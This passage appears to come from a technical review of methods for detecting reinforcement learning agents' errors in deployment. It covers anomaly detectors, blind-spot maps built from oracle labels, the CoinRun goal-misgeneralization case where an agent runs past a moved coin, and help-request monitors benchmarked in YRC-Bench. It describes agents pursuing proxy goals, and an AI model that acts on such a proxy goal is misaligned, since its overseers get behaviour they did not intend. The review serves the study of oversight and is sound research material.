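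The rule for stopping the agent uses a running average, which a Kalman filter estimates from the noisy scores. On a black background, the average stayed within its normal range. On a background with a grey level of 15 out of 255, which is close to black, it left that range by step 50, and the rule would have replaced the agent with a safer controller.

This version detects changes clearly better than the ordinary one. The poster on which Selby and Staley present these results reports no game scores, so it doesn't show whether the detector also predicts bad play. They define unfamiliar states as unsafe, so every correctly detected change counts as a correct alarm.

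A slightly grey background doesn't change the path of the ball or where the paddle has to be, so it is irrelevant to the task as long as the ball remains visible. It may still affect the policy, because the agent saw only black backgrounds in training and had no reason to learn to ignore the difference. The detector uses image features that the policy learned, so an alarm suggests that something inside the network has changed. It doesn't show whether the action will change, because the final layers may discard the difference.

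The test is easy to do in a video game. One would run the agent on every shade of grey without stopping it, compare its actions with those it takes in the same positions on black, and record its scores. If it plays as well at grey level 15 as on black, stopping it at step 50 is a false alarm that ends the game early, and raising β has made the detector worse at predicting errors. If it plays much worse, the same alarm is a useful early warning.

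## Errors in states that look normal to the agent

A policy can also err when nothing the robot observes is unusual. The warehouse robot sped up in front of a forklift that failed to give way, because it could not tell that forklift from the ones that do. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a case a blind spot. They look for blind spots by asking an oracle about the policy's actions, without computing an anomaly score.

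Their example is a car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. When a real ambulance comes close, the car keeps driving although it should pull over. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), which extends the earlier paper, adds that the ambulance and a big white car may look identical in the car's representation. Driving on would then be right for one and wrong for the other, so further training could not fully repair the policy.

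### One bad match is enough

In the formal version, several real states map to the same simulator state, and the agent can tell only simulator states apart. The oracle supplies a function A(s, a), which is 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not. Let π_sim be the policy from the simulator. A simulator state s_sim is a blind spot if

A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1 for at least one real state s_real that maps to s_sim

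A blind spot is a property of an observation, but a policy error happens in a particular real state, so the policy may act acceptably on most visits to a blind spot. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* mentions a situation that the system handles acceptably 90% of the time but that still counts as a blind spot. An alarm on every visit to that situation would have a precision of 10%.

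The definition also shows why an anomaly detector fails here. The detector computes its score from the observation, so if a forklift that yields and one that doesn't produce the same observation, they get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. Suppose the robot meets this observation 100 times and the forklift fails to give way in 10 of them. The detector either raises 90 false alarms along with the 10 correct ones or misses all 10 errors. Fitting the detector better cannot change this, because the observation doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. In practice the detector will miss the errors, because forklifts at junctions were common in the simulator and so get low scores.

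A detector that also uses the next few observations might flag that the forklift isn't slowing down, but only after the robot has sped up.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues dismiss anomaly detection in two sentences because blind spots "are not rare instances" but regions where the training and test environments don't match. This reason is weak on its own, since the same paper describes blind spots as often rare in the data, and a detector fitted on simulator recordings can flag an unfamiliar state however often it recurs in deployment. The extended version adds the much better reason that outlier detection needs features that distinguish the novel cases, which the agent doesn't have. Neither paper runs an anomaly detector for comparison, but the argument doesn't need an experiment when novel and familiar states produce identical observations.

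### A bad fruit and a copper pipe

Both experiments use small games with a feature that the agent cannot observe. In Catcher, fruits fall straight down at a constant speed, and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom of the screen or keeps it still. The agent observes only the paddle's horizontal position x_p and the fruit's position (x_f, y_f). In training, the reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get under the fruit.

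The "real" version of the game is the same on the left half of the screen, but on the right half some of the fruits are bad. The reward for a bad fruit is |x_p − x_f|, which grows as the paddle moves away, with a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath. The agent doesn't observe the type of fruit, so it moves under the bad ones too. From the game's description, bad fruits seem to fall exactly like good ones. If so, even a detector that followed the whole fall would detect nothing unusual unless it also had access to the reward.

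Ramakrishnan and colleagues prefer predicting blind spots to retraining the policy, because the retrained policy would still have to choose one action for both fruits. But retraining could help more than this suggests. If the screen is 20 columns wide and nine in ten fruits on the right are good, the average reward is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8 directly under a fruit and 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 1 = 17.2 one column to the side. A retrained agent would learn to wait beside the fruit to avoid the penalty, and would score only slightly less than an agent that could tell the fruits apart. However, it would have to incur some penalties first, which is unacceptable when the penalty stands for a collision. There may also be no harmless compromise between driving on and pulling over for an ambulance.

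The second game is a variant of FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly through the gap between two pipes. The agent observes the heights of the two pipes and the bird, the bird's speed, and its distance from the pipes. It can flap or do nothing. It receives +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing and +0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height. It therefore learns to fly high and swoop down when the gap is low.

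In the real version, some pipes are steel and others copper, and the agent cannot observe the material. Near low copper pipes the bird should stay low, supposedly because of heavy wind. The agent now receives +0.1 for flying low there and −100 for flying high. The paper describes changes to the reward but none to the bird's movement. If wind actually pushed the bird off course, a detector that predicts the next state might detect it.

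### Asking an oracle

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) had already searched for errors that classifiers make with high confidence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the method as grouping inputs into clusters, then sampling the clusters where mistakes seem most likely. They consider it hard to apply to reinforcement learning, partly because a policy influences which states the agent encounters and partly because some rare errors may be catastrophic.

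For their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built the oracle in software. They trained a second agent on the real version of each game, with the hidden feature visible, and used its Q-values to compute the gap in value between the best action and every other action in each state. They set the oracle's tolerance at a chosen percentile of these gaps. The lenient oracle used the 95th percentile in Catcher, so it rejected only the worst 5% of possible mistakes, and the 70th in FlappyBird. A strict oracle accepted only the best action.

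The choice of oracle therefore determines which observations count as blind spots. Moving slightly too slowly towards a good fruit is an error under the strict oracle, whereas the errors under the lenient one are mostly dangerous moves that an operator would care about.

The agent can collect the oracle's opinion in five ways, which differ in who chooses the states and in what the label means:

| Feedback | Who chooses the states | When the agent records "unacceptable" |
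|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | Chance | The oracle rejects the policy's action |
| Random states, compared | Chance | The oracle's action differs from the policy's |
| Demonstrations, compared | The oracle, while playing | The oracle's action differs from the policy's |
| Demonstrations with review | The oracle, while playing | The actions differ, and the oracle rejects the policy's action on review |
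| Corrections | The policy, until the oracle steps in | The oracle stops the agent and gives another action |

All five suffer from what the paper calls state representation noise. The oracle judges the real state, but the agent can only record the judgment for the observation it sees, so the same observation may be labeled "acceptable" when the fruit is good and "unacceptable" when it is bad. An observation is certainly a blind spot if the oracle has rejected the policy's action there even once, but it may still be one if every label so far is "acceptable", because the next fruit may be bad.

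Comparing the policy's actions with the expert's adds action mismatch noise, because the agent still records an error when the two actions differ but both are fine. This happens more often with a lenient oracle, which accepts many actions besides its own.

### From labels to a map of blind spots

The next step is to decide, from its labels, how likely each observation is to be a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard way of combining unreliable labels. Let α be the share of observations that are blind spots. Let q be the probability that a label is "unacceptable" at a blind spot, and r the same probability at a safe observation. If an observation has n₀ acceptable and n₁ unacceptable labels, then

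P(blind spot) = α qⁿ¹ (1 − q)ⁿ⁰ / (α qⁿ¹ (1 − q)ⁿ⁰ + (1 − α) rⁿ¹ (1 − r)ⁿ⁰)

Nobody knows α, q and r in advance. The algorithm starts from the average label at each observation, estimates the three numbers from those averages, recomputes the probabilities with the formula, and repeats until nothing changes.

When the oracle judges the policy's own actions, safe observations never receive an unacceptable label, so r is zero. One unacceptable label then raises the probability that the observation is unsafe to 1, while acceptable labels lower it gradually. With α = 0.2 and q = 0.1, ten labels, all acceptable, reduce it from 20% to 8%, and thirty reduce it to about 1%. A majority vote would classify the observation as safe even if one of the ten labels were unacceptable.

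The formula uses a single q for all blind spots, so it can underestimate the probability of a blind spot where errors are very rare. If the policy errs at a blind spot only once in a hundred visits, there is about a 74% chance that thirty labels will all be acceptable. With the numbers above, the algorithm would then put the probability of a blind spot at about 1%.

Labels cover only the observations the agent has met. To predict labels for other observations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and give more weight to observations whose labels are more certain. Blind spots are usually a small minority, and a forest trained on such data tends to classify everything as safe. Oversampling counters this by repeating the blind spots in the training data until there are as many of them as safe observations.

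A forest trained on this balanced data overestimates how common blind spots are. The researchers therefore set aside 30% of the data and choose the threshold at which the forest flags a share of it equal to α, the Dawid-Skene estimate of how common blind spots are. Unlike an anomaly detector's threshold, this one depends on an estimate of the failure rate, so a poor estimate leads to a poor threshold.

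The result, which Robohub describes as a kind of heat map, assigns a probability to every observation. In deployment, the agent requests the best action from the oracle whenever the probability exceeds the threshold, and otherwise follows its own policy.

### Random labels and realistic ones

The main measure of the map's accuracy is the F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. It is high only when both are high. Here P and R concern observations that are blind spots, not individual policy errors. On Catcher observations for which the agent had received no label, Ramakrishnan and colleagues obtained these scores:

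| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Labels on randomly chosen states work very well with a strict oracle, and the noise from comparing actions hardly matters. But nobody can place a real car in thousands of random traffic situations and ask an expert about each one. With feedback people could realistically give, the F1 score drops to less than half. The states that an expert or a supervised policy visits are a skewed sample of the states where the policy might fail.

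In Catcher, a good player moves away from bad fruits, so demonstrations contain almost no observations near them, even though the agent's own policy leads there. Corrections include observations closer to bad fruits, because the agent is in control until the oracle steps in. A lenient oracle steps in late enough for the agent to collect labels near them, but a strict oracle corrects the first deviation, which makes corrections about as uninformative as demonstrations.

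Reviewing the demonstrations removes the false errors, but it hurts when the oracle is lenient. The review correctly marks the policy's actions far from the bad fruit as acceptable, which leaves few actions labelled unacceptable. The agent then moves towards the fruit and reaches observations that no demonstration covered, where the map is of little use.

Without the review, the map flags many harmless observations far from the fruit. The agent asks for help there, the oracle steers it away, and it never reaches the danger. A map with an F1 score of only 0.274 can therefore still protect the agent quite well. But it is of little use for understanding how the policy fails, because it marks where the agent departs from the expert rather than where it gets hurt.

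The FlappyBird results with a lenient oracle show how much protection the maps gave:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations with review | −373.46 | 5% |
| Map from demonstrations, compared | −186.46 | 23% |
| Map from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |

With the map from corrections, the agent closes 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking at only 14% of steps. Its score of −125 is still equivalent to more than one of the large penalties. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't compare it with an agent that asks at a random 14% of steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from asking in the right places.

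The agent earned less reward with the map from reviewed demonstrations than with no map. The review had cleared the early part of the flight, where the expert flew low, so the agent didn't ask for help there and flew high. This explains why its reward was close to that of the agent that never asks for help, but not why it was lower.

### Labelling places the agent never reached

A correction prevents the accident, so no one sees what the policy would have done next. Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked how much this matters by letting the policy play Catcher without interruption while the oracle only recorded its judgments. The resulting map was much better, but collecting labels this way on a real road would mean letting the car crash.

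As a safe substitute, they predict the next observations. They use the correction data to estimate how one observation leads to another under each action, then copy every unacceptable label to the observations that would probably have followed. In Catcher, the agent then performed about as well as with labels from uninterrupted play. In FlappyBird, its reward came closer to the reward it earned with constant requests. Some safe observations also receive the unacceptable label, so the agent may ask more often than it needs to.

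The reward also rose in both games as the researchers added more corrections to an initial set of demonstrations, which had 250 labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird.

The extended paper also tests an expert who chooses at random among acceptable actions instead of always choosing the best one, and a policy that had too little training in the simulator. These are the Catcher results with a lenient oracle's demonstrations and 50,000 labels:

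| Expert | Simulator policy | Accuracy of Dawid-Skene | F1 on unseen observations | Reward | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Acceptable | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Undertrained | 0.388 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Acceptable | Undertrained | 0.944 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

A worse expert can make the labels easier to interpret. An optimal expert always agrees with an optimal policy on the left half of the screen, where the simulator was correct, but in the safe parts of the right half the two sometimes choose different acceptable actions. The Dawid-Skene algorithm splits the observations into those with no disagreement and all the others, so it classifies many safe ones as blind spots. An expert who varies between acceptable actions sometimes disagrees with the policy on both halves. The safe observations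 then look alike, and the blind spots stand out because disagreement is more frequent there.

The forest trained on these labels also ranked observations far better, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.6 for an optimal expert. Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots are and so set the threshold too high. When the researchers supplied the true share of blind spots, the reward was much higher than with an optimal expert. As with the image monitors that Dang and colleagues tested, good ranking did not guarantee a good threshold. One remedy is to take a third of the labels from optimal demonstrations, which give a more cautious estimate of the share, and the rest from varied ones.

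According to the abstract, the models did better without an optimal expert and an optimal policy. The labels did improve, as did the F1 score by a small margin. With both the expert and the policy suboptimal, the reward was 17.7, well below the original 44.9, though with under a third as many requests. The researchers point out that the undertrained policy's high reward is partly a side effect of how the game works, because a policy that is bad at chasing fruit is also slower to get under bad fruit.

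### Clues in the features that remain

The method can find blind spots in new places only if they correlate with something the agent observes. In Catcher they do, because bad fruits fall only on the right and the agent observes the fruit's position. Similarly, a self-driving car with no category for ambulances might still distinguish them by their size or colour.

The agent can use the correlation to judge where to be careful, but not whether a particular fruit is bad. If one in ten fruits on the right is bad, nine in ten of the fruits it asks about there are harmless. If bad fruits fell everywhere with the same frequency, a perfect map would mark dangerous approaches on both sides of the screen, and the agent would have to ask about twice as often. The map would be correct by the definition but would save the oracle little time.

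A different failure occurs if the blind spots are scattered without any pattern. Labels from one column of the screen then don't help the forest predict blind spots in the next, so the agent knows only about observations that have labels of their own. The forest's predictions can also become outdated. If bad fruits later begin to fall on the left, the old labels still mark that side as safe, and the observations there look as familiar as before.

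In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) study an agent that receives the necessary features but learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. An anomaly detector could flag something the agent ignores, such as an ambulance. But it would also flag every change that is irrelevant to the policy, such as a new colour of tree, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect its precision to be low.

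They address this by finding which of the ignored features a human uses. They fit a simple model that imitates the human's actions in demonstrations, keep the features that the model relies on, and remove those that add nothing to what the agent already uses. When the agent and the human would act differently, the method labels the agent's state a blind spot if one of the remaining features is present, and otherwise treats the difference as a human mistake. Two random forests then estimate how likely the agent and the human are to err, and the agent or human with the lower estimate takes control.

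In one test, the agent drove on a three-lane highway. The simulator had cars, trucks and green trees, but the real world also had ambulances, and its trees were red. The demonstrator, here another trained program rather than a person, could handle ambulances but not trucks. With enough demonstrations, sharing control in this way earned nearly as much reward as the best hand-off rule the researchers could train directly in the real world.

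The researchers then ran the method without feature selection. It treated the red trees as a sign of danger and, because they were everywhere, always gave control to the human. This version still used labels from demonstrations, so it doesn't test an anomaly detector, but the harmless change caused the kind of error the researchers expect from one.

The approach cannot find a danger that both drivers overlook, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues exclude such cases. It also depends on the available features. The researchers write that if a noisy feature picks out only 30% of ambulances, the agent can learn to hand over control for those. The other 70% look like ordinary traffic, and finding them would require a better sensor.

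All three papers use small simulated tasks with hand-chosen features, and none uses labels from real people. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect human corrections to arrive late, so the agent would have to work out which of its recent actions the person objected to. Camera images add another difficulty because the agent almost never receives exactly the same image twice. The method would have to group similar images before combining their labels, and grouping ambulances with white cars would recreate the same blind spot.

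## Anomaly detection and the moved coin in CoinRun

The agent in the highway test could observe ambulances but had learned to ignore them. The best-known example of this kind of fault comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

### A coin that was always on the right

In the ordinary version of CoinRun, the coin lies at the far right of every level, and a trained agent reaches it reliably. Lauro Langosco and colleagues built a second version in which the coin can be anywhere. An agent trained on the first version keeps running to the right in the second and jumps over the coin if the coin is in its way.

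This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent has learned a proxy goal (get to the right end) instead of the true goal (get the coin). Both goals earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no incentive to learn the true one, but they no longer coincide in deployment. The coin's position matters to the task but doesn't affect the policy's actions, like the shine on the wet warehouse floor.

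It is hard to say which action is the error. The value gap used so far compares an action with the best one and assumes perfect play afterwards. A perfect player who takes one step too far turns round and gets the coin two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.999, that delay reduces the return by at most 10 × (1 − 0.999²), or about 0.02 out of a reward of 10, which is within any sensible tolerance. The agent fails because it repeats this small loss and never turns round. If the Q-value instead assumes that the agent continues with its own policy, it identifies the jump over the coin as the error, as one would expect, because walking on from just before the coin earns 10 and jumping over it earns nothing.

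*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring task failure. The agent earns 10 if it gets the coin and 0 if it hits a monster or runs out of time. The paper examines whether an agent with this fault does better if it can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

### Asking for help one step at a time

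Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained the first on the ordinary game and the second on the game with the moved coin. The second agent, called the expert, stands in for a human supervisor. At every step, a rule determines whether the first agent gets help. When it does, the expert chooses the action for that step only.

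The researchers plotted average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, so one rule beats another if it yields a higher average reward at the same share. They set no penalty for asking because the burden of providing help varies so much between applications. They ran each experiment on 1,000 randomly generated levels. With this many levels, and about half the runs succeeding, the difference between two average rewards has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

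The first five rules use the agent's uncertainty about its own action. As in the drone experiment, the policy network computes action probabilities from raw scores called logits. The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities. Suppose three actions have logits of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, which give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent draws the second action.

| Signal | The agent asks when the signal is | Value in the example |
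|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Low | 0.7 |
| Highest logit | Low | 2.0 |
| Probability of the drawn action | Low | 0.2 |
| Logit of the drawn action | Low | 0.75 |
| Entropy, −Σ p ln p | High | 0.80 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With three actions, it ranges from 0, when one action has probability 1, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the values they recorded in the ordinary game. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks for help whenever its preferred action has a lower probability than the preferred action had on 80% of training steps.

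The agent earned more with each of the five rules than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and the rules did not differ significantly from one another. But the number of requests suggests the agent hardly reacted to the moved coin. A threshold at a given percentile led to requests on almost exactly that percentage of steps in the new levels. If the moved coin had made the agent noticeably less certain overall, the 20th-percentile threshold would have triggered requests on well over 20% of steps.

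The agent also asked for help in the wrong places, mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin at the wall, so it never had to learn what to do there afterwards. It could then be uncertain at the wall even if its network contained no information about coins.

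By the time the agent reaches the wall, it has already missed the coin. A request for help there is also hard to use, because the expert controls only one step. The expert can move the agent left, but if the agent is confident again there, it runs back to the wall.

### Deep SVDD on pictures and on the policy's features

Because warnings based on uncertainty about actions came so late, Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector that scores the observation. They expected it to respond as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level, which never happens in training.

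They chose Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). PyTorch-OOD's *Deep One-Class Learning*, a tutorial for a software library, describes how it works. A neural network f with adjustable weights θ turns each example x into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. Training adjusts the weights to bring the points for the nominal data as close as possible to a single centre μ. With n nominal examples, the network minimises

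(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − μ‖²

In Deep SVDD, the anomaly score of a new example is its distance from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance also measures distance from a centre, but it uses features chosen in advance, whereas Deep SVDD learns its own.

Ideally, unfamiliar examples will land further from μ, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A network that sends every picture to μ achieves a perfect loss of zero and detects nothing. More generally, the network reduces its loss by discarding whatever varies among normal examples. In ordinary CoinRun, only pictures near the end of the level contain a coin, so training pushes the network to discard information about whether a coin is present. Only the combination of a coin and more level to its right is abnormal, and training doesn't particularly push the network to preserve information about that combination.

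Trinh and colleagues fitted Deep SVDD to observations from the agent's runs in the ordinary game. One version used the raw image, and the other used the latent representation, which is the activations in the policy network's second-to-last layer. Using the latent representation should reduce false alarms from backgrounds and ground colours, because the policy network can discard details that don't affect its actions. But in CoinRun it may also have discarded information about the coin, which the task depends on.

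The version with the latent representation did clearly better than the five action signals, while the version with the raw picture did only barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. With the latent representation, the agent asked for help throughout the level instead of mainly at the end, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the coin's appearance in the middle.

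### Asking at random

The agent could earn more reward even if the alarms had nothing to do with the coin. Trinh and colleagues compared the detectors with an agent that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat all five action signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

Random requests are spread over the whole level, so many come before the agent has passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this early guidance explains the result. The expert was trained on the new levels, so letting it take some of the steps helps even if those steps are chosen at random.

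Asking for help at random is a useful control because its precision and recall are known in advance. Asking on a random 10% of steps catches, on average, 10% of the errors, and the share of requests that fall on errors equals the base error rate. The resulting reward is therefore a baseline for help given without any information about where the policy errs. The FlappyBird experiment lacked this comparison.

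A detector that earns more reward than no help may therefore be unable to predict errors. Even earning more than asking at random would not prove that the alarms coincide with errors, because the reward also depends on what a single step of help can achieve. Suppose the agent asks for help exactly when it is about to jump over the coin. The expert steps towards the coin instead, but if the coin is still two steps away, the agent can jump on the next step and miss it anyway, in which case the alarm was correct but added no reward.

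The opposite can happen at a fork where the coin lies on the lower path. The expert may take that path while the agent would have taken the upper one. A perfect player could have gone up and come back, so the agent's choice would not have been an error under the value-gap definition. But this agent never comes back, so the expert's help gains it a reward of 10.

Trinh and colleagues examined where the requests occurred but did not report precision or recall. Their timing evidence is still more informative than the reward curves because it shows that the action signals mostly responded too late.

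### Where help would have been useful

The random baseline did so well that Trinh and colleagues tested whether any improvement was possible. They used PPO to train two policies that only choose whether the agent or the expert acts, one based on the picture and the other on the agent's latent representation. They trained both on the new levels with the expert present, which a real engineer usually could not do, so the policies estimate an upper bound on performance and are not practical detectors.

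Both earned far more than every other method. They also beat the expert playing alone, so on some steps the original agent's action must have been at least as useful as the expert's, which makes the expert an imperfect oracle.

The two policies asked for help in different places:

| Input to the upper-bound policy | Steps with a request, coin visible | Steps with a request, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
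| Picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The picture-based policy asked for help only when a coin was in view, and even then it left the agent in control on almost nine steps in ten. A perfect detector of misplaced coins would raise an alarm on every step with a coin in view, so it would ask for help nearly nine times as often on those steps. An agent with a misplaced coin in view is likely to go wrong soon, but most of the steps before then may need no correction.

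The policy with the latent representation tended to hand control to the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. The coin was on a ledge in a sizeable part of the training data, so a policy that could not detect the coin could still do well by handing over control there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all, which would explain why the action signals and the latent version of Deep SVDD did not respond to it.

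The conclusion is plausible because the agent could earn full reward in training by running to the right, whether or not it recognised the coin. If the conclusion is correct, the moved coin would resemble a blind spot caused by a missing feature, except that the picture contains the feature and the policy network discards it.

But the percentages in the table don't prove it. The latent-based policy asked more than twice as often when the coin was out of view, so its requests were correlated with the coin's visibility. Trinh and colleagues attribute its behaviour to ledges, but if coins often lie on ledges, we might expect more requests with a coin in view, not fewer. The policy may have asked mainly on the approach, before the coin appeared, or the latent representation may contain some information about the coin. Erasing the coin from a picture and checking whether the request changes would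 help distinguish these explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic's method for finding causal confusion uses the same kind of intervention.

Training a simple classifier to predict from the latent representation whether a coin is visible would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report one. A policy trained for reward is a poor substitute, because once it has found a good strategy based on ledges, it gains little from extracting a faint signal about the coin. The researchers also took the representation from only one layer. Earlier layers might contain information about the coin that later ones discard, in which case a detector attached to an earlier layer could do better. They tested 1,000 levels but describe training only one agent of this kind, so the result might differ for another training run.

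Trinh and colleagues also conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. But their expert, which they also trained with PPO, learned to get the coin when its position varied, so the fault comes at least partly from the training levels. Varying the coin's position in those levels would be an obvious fix for anyone who knew in advance that it mattered.

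The experiment gives good support to the narrower claim that the images contained enough information to ask for help at the right time, and that PPO could learn to use it when trained on the new levels. Deep SVDD received the same images but had no reward to make the coin matter more than a change in the background.

### Nineteen more environments

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a benchmark for "yield and request control" (YRC). At each step, a coordinator decides whether the trained agent, called the novice, or an expert should act. In the hardest version, YRC-0, engineers must prepare the coordinator without access to the expert or the new tasks.

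An earlier preprint of the benchmark, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compares 23 methods in 19 environments:

| Suite | Environments | Change between training and test | How the novice learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, small grid worlds | 3 | Larger or more complex grids | PPO |
| Procgen, video games | 11 | Hard levels instead of easy ones | PPO |
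| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | New object shapes and colours | Imitation of 100 demonstrations |

The CLIPort results concern imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, but the preprint describes its test levels as harder versions of the training levels, so the benchmark doesn't directly repeat the moved-coin experiment.

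Unlike the original experiment, the benchmark deducts reward for each step of help. To set the penalty, Danesh and colleagues run the expert alone on the new tasks and divide its average return by its average number of steps. The penalty for each step of help is a fraction α of this amount. Suppose the expert earns 8 in 40 steps, or 0.2 per step. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step, so a coordinator that always asks for help ends with 8 − 4 = 4. A coordinator that asks on only eight steps and still collects the full 8 ends with 7.2. The final score is the area under the curve of average return against α, so a good coordinator has to do well under both small and large penalties.

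Duo-AI's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for such pairs of agents, includes an optional penalty for switching between them. Random asking incurs this penalty often. With requests on a random 10% of steps in a 100-step episode, control switches between the agents about 18 times on average, whereas ten requests in a row need only two switches. A human supervisor would find random asking almost unusable, so it works better as an experimental baseline than as a practical method.

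Without access to the expert or the new tasks, engineers also can't directly choose a detector's threshold. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation on the training tasks. They undertrain a second novice, giving it half the usual training in MiniGrid and Procgen and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in CLIPort. This novice stands in for the struggling agent, and the original novice, which has mastered the training tasks, stands in for the expert. On the new tasks, they use the threshold that scored best in this simulation.

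The rehearsal pairs a weak agent with a strong helper but doesn't change the tasks. An anomaly detector therefore receives roughly the kinds of observations it was fitted on, apart from any unusual states the undertrained novice reaches. The rehearsal can inform how often the novice should ask for help, but it gives little information about whether high anomaly scores on new tasks coincide with errors.

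When Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds under the true test conditions instead, performance improved little in most environments, though CoinRun and another video game, Bossfight, were clear exceptions. However, they had excluded environments where they could not make the undertrained novice weak enough, and they noted that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. The rehearsal's good results therefore come from environments selected partly because it suited them. The method also requires an estimate of how well the novice does on the new tasks, which would otherwise be unavailable in YRC-0.

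Of the 23 methods, 16 were practical and seven were upper bounds. Five of the practical methods used confidence signals. Three of these signals were the same as in the CoinRun experiment, and the new ones were the margin between the two most likely actions and an energy score that combines all the logits. Another seven methods were versions of Deep SVDD, one for each combination of the raw observation, the novice's hidden features and its action probabilities. The remaining four were random asking with a tuned probability and three fixed rules (always ask, never ask, toss a coin).

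No practical method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. One of the four methods with the most wins did not use the rehearsal, so it was one of the fixed rules. These counts can't support a finer ranking. If 16 equally good methods competed in 19 environments, each would have about an 11% chance of winning at least three, so one or two would probably do so by luck.

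The Deep SVDD results also need some caution because the preprint contradicts itself about when the novice asks for help. In the main text, the novice asks when an observation lies far from the centre, but in the appendix, it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. The appendix description may be a slip, but if the software worked that way, the novice asked for help in the situations that looked most familiar.

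To measure the remaining room for improvement, Danesh and colleagues again trained coordinators with PPO on the new tasks, with the expert present. They explain in Duo-AI's *Skyline* that they did not use people for this because people can't reliably judge when an AI agent needs help. The agent may find a situation hard that a person finds easy, or the reverse.

Confidence signals or Deep SVDD came close to the upper bound in three environments. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the highest logit matched the upper bound. In LavaGap, where a wrong step into lava is fatal, the margin signal and Deep SVDD with the novice's hidden features and action probabilities came closest. In Climber, a Procgen game, the confidence signals were statistically indistinguishable from the upper bound. Anomaly detection can therefore work well in this setting, but LavaGap is the only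 one of the three environments where the preprint lists Deep SVDD among the best methods.

The gap was much larger in CLIPort. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best practical methods, which used confidence signals, scored 0.73, while even the worst upper-bound coordinator scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the upper bound exceeded the practical methods by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

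The worst coordinator in the packing task used only the novice's action probabilities, as do most of the confidence signals, so missing information can't fully explain the gap in that task. The trained coordinator had learned which patterns of probabilities mean the novice needs help on the new tasks, whereas a confidence signal reduces the probabilities to one number and compares it with a threshold.

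Missing information does seem to matter in other environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, the upper-bound coordinators did better when they received the raw observation than when they received only the novice's hidden features or outputs. The advantage was larger in Procgen and CLIPort, where the observations are images, than in MiniGrid, where a short symbolic description already contains most of what matters. This suggests that policies often discard information that would help predict when they need assistance, as the CoinRun agent seems to have done with the coin.

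Danesh and colleagues also replaced the threshold rules with the coordinators trained on the new tasks, still using the rehearsal to choose among them. Performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that threshold rules are too simple and recommend searching among more complex ones. But the new coordinators were more complex and had also practised on the test tasks with the real expert, so the improvement can't be attributed to complexity alone. A better threshold on the same scores is unlikely to close the gap, since even thresholds chosen under test conditions brought little improvement in most environments. The experiment doesn't show whether a more complex rule could learn where the policy errs without training on its failures in the new tasks.

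## Benchmarks that inject faults into trajectories

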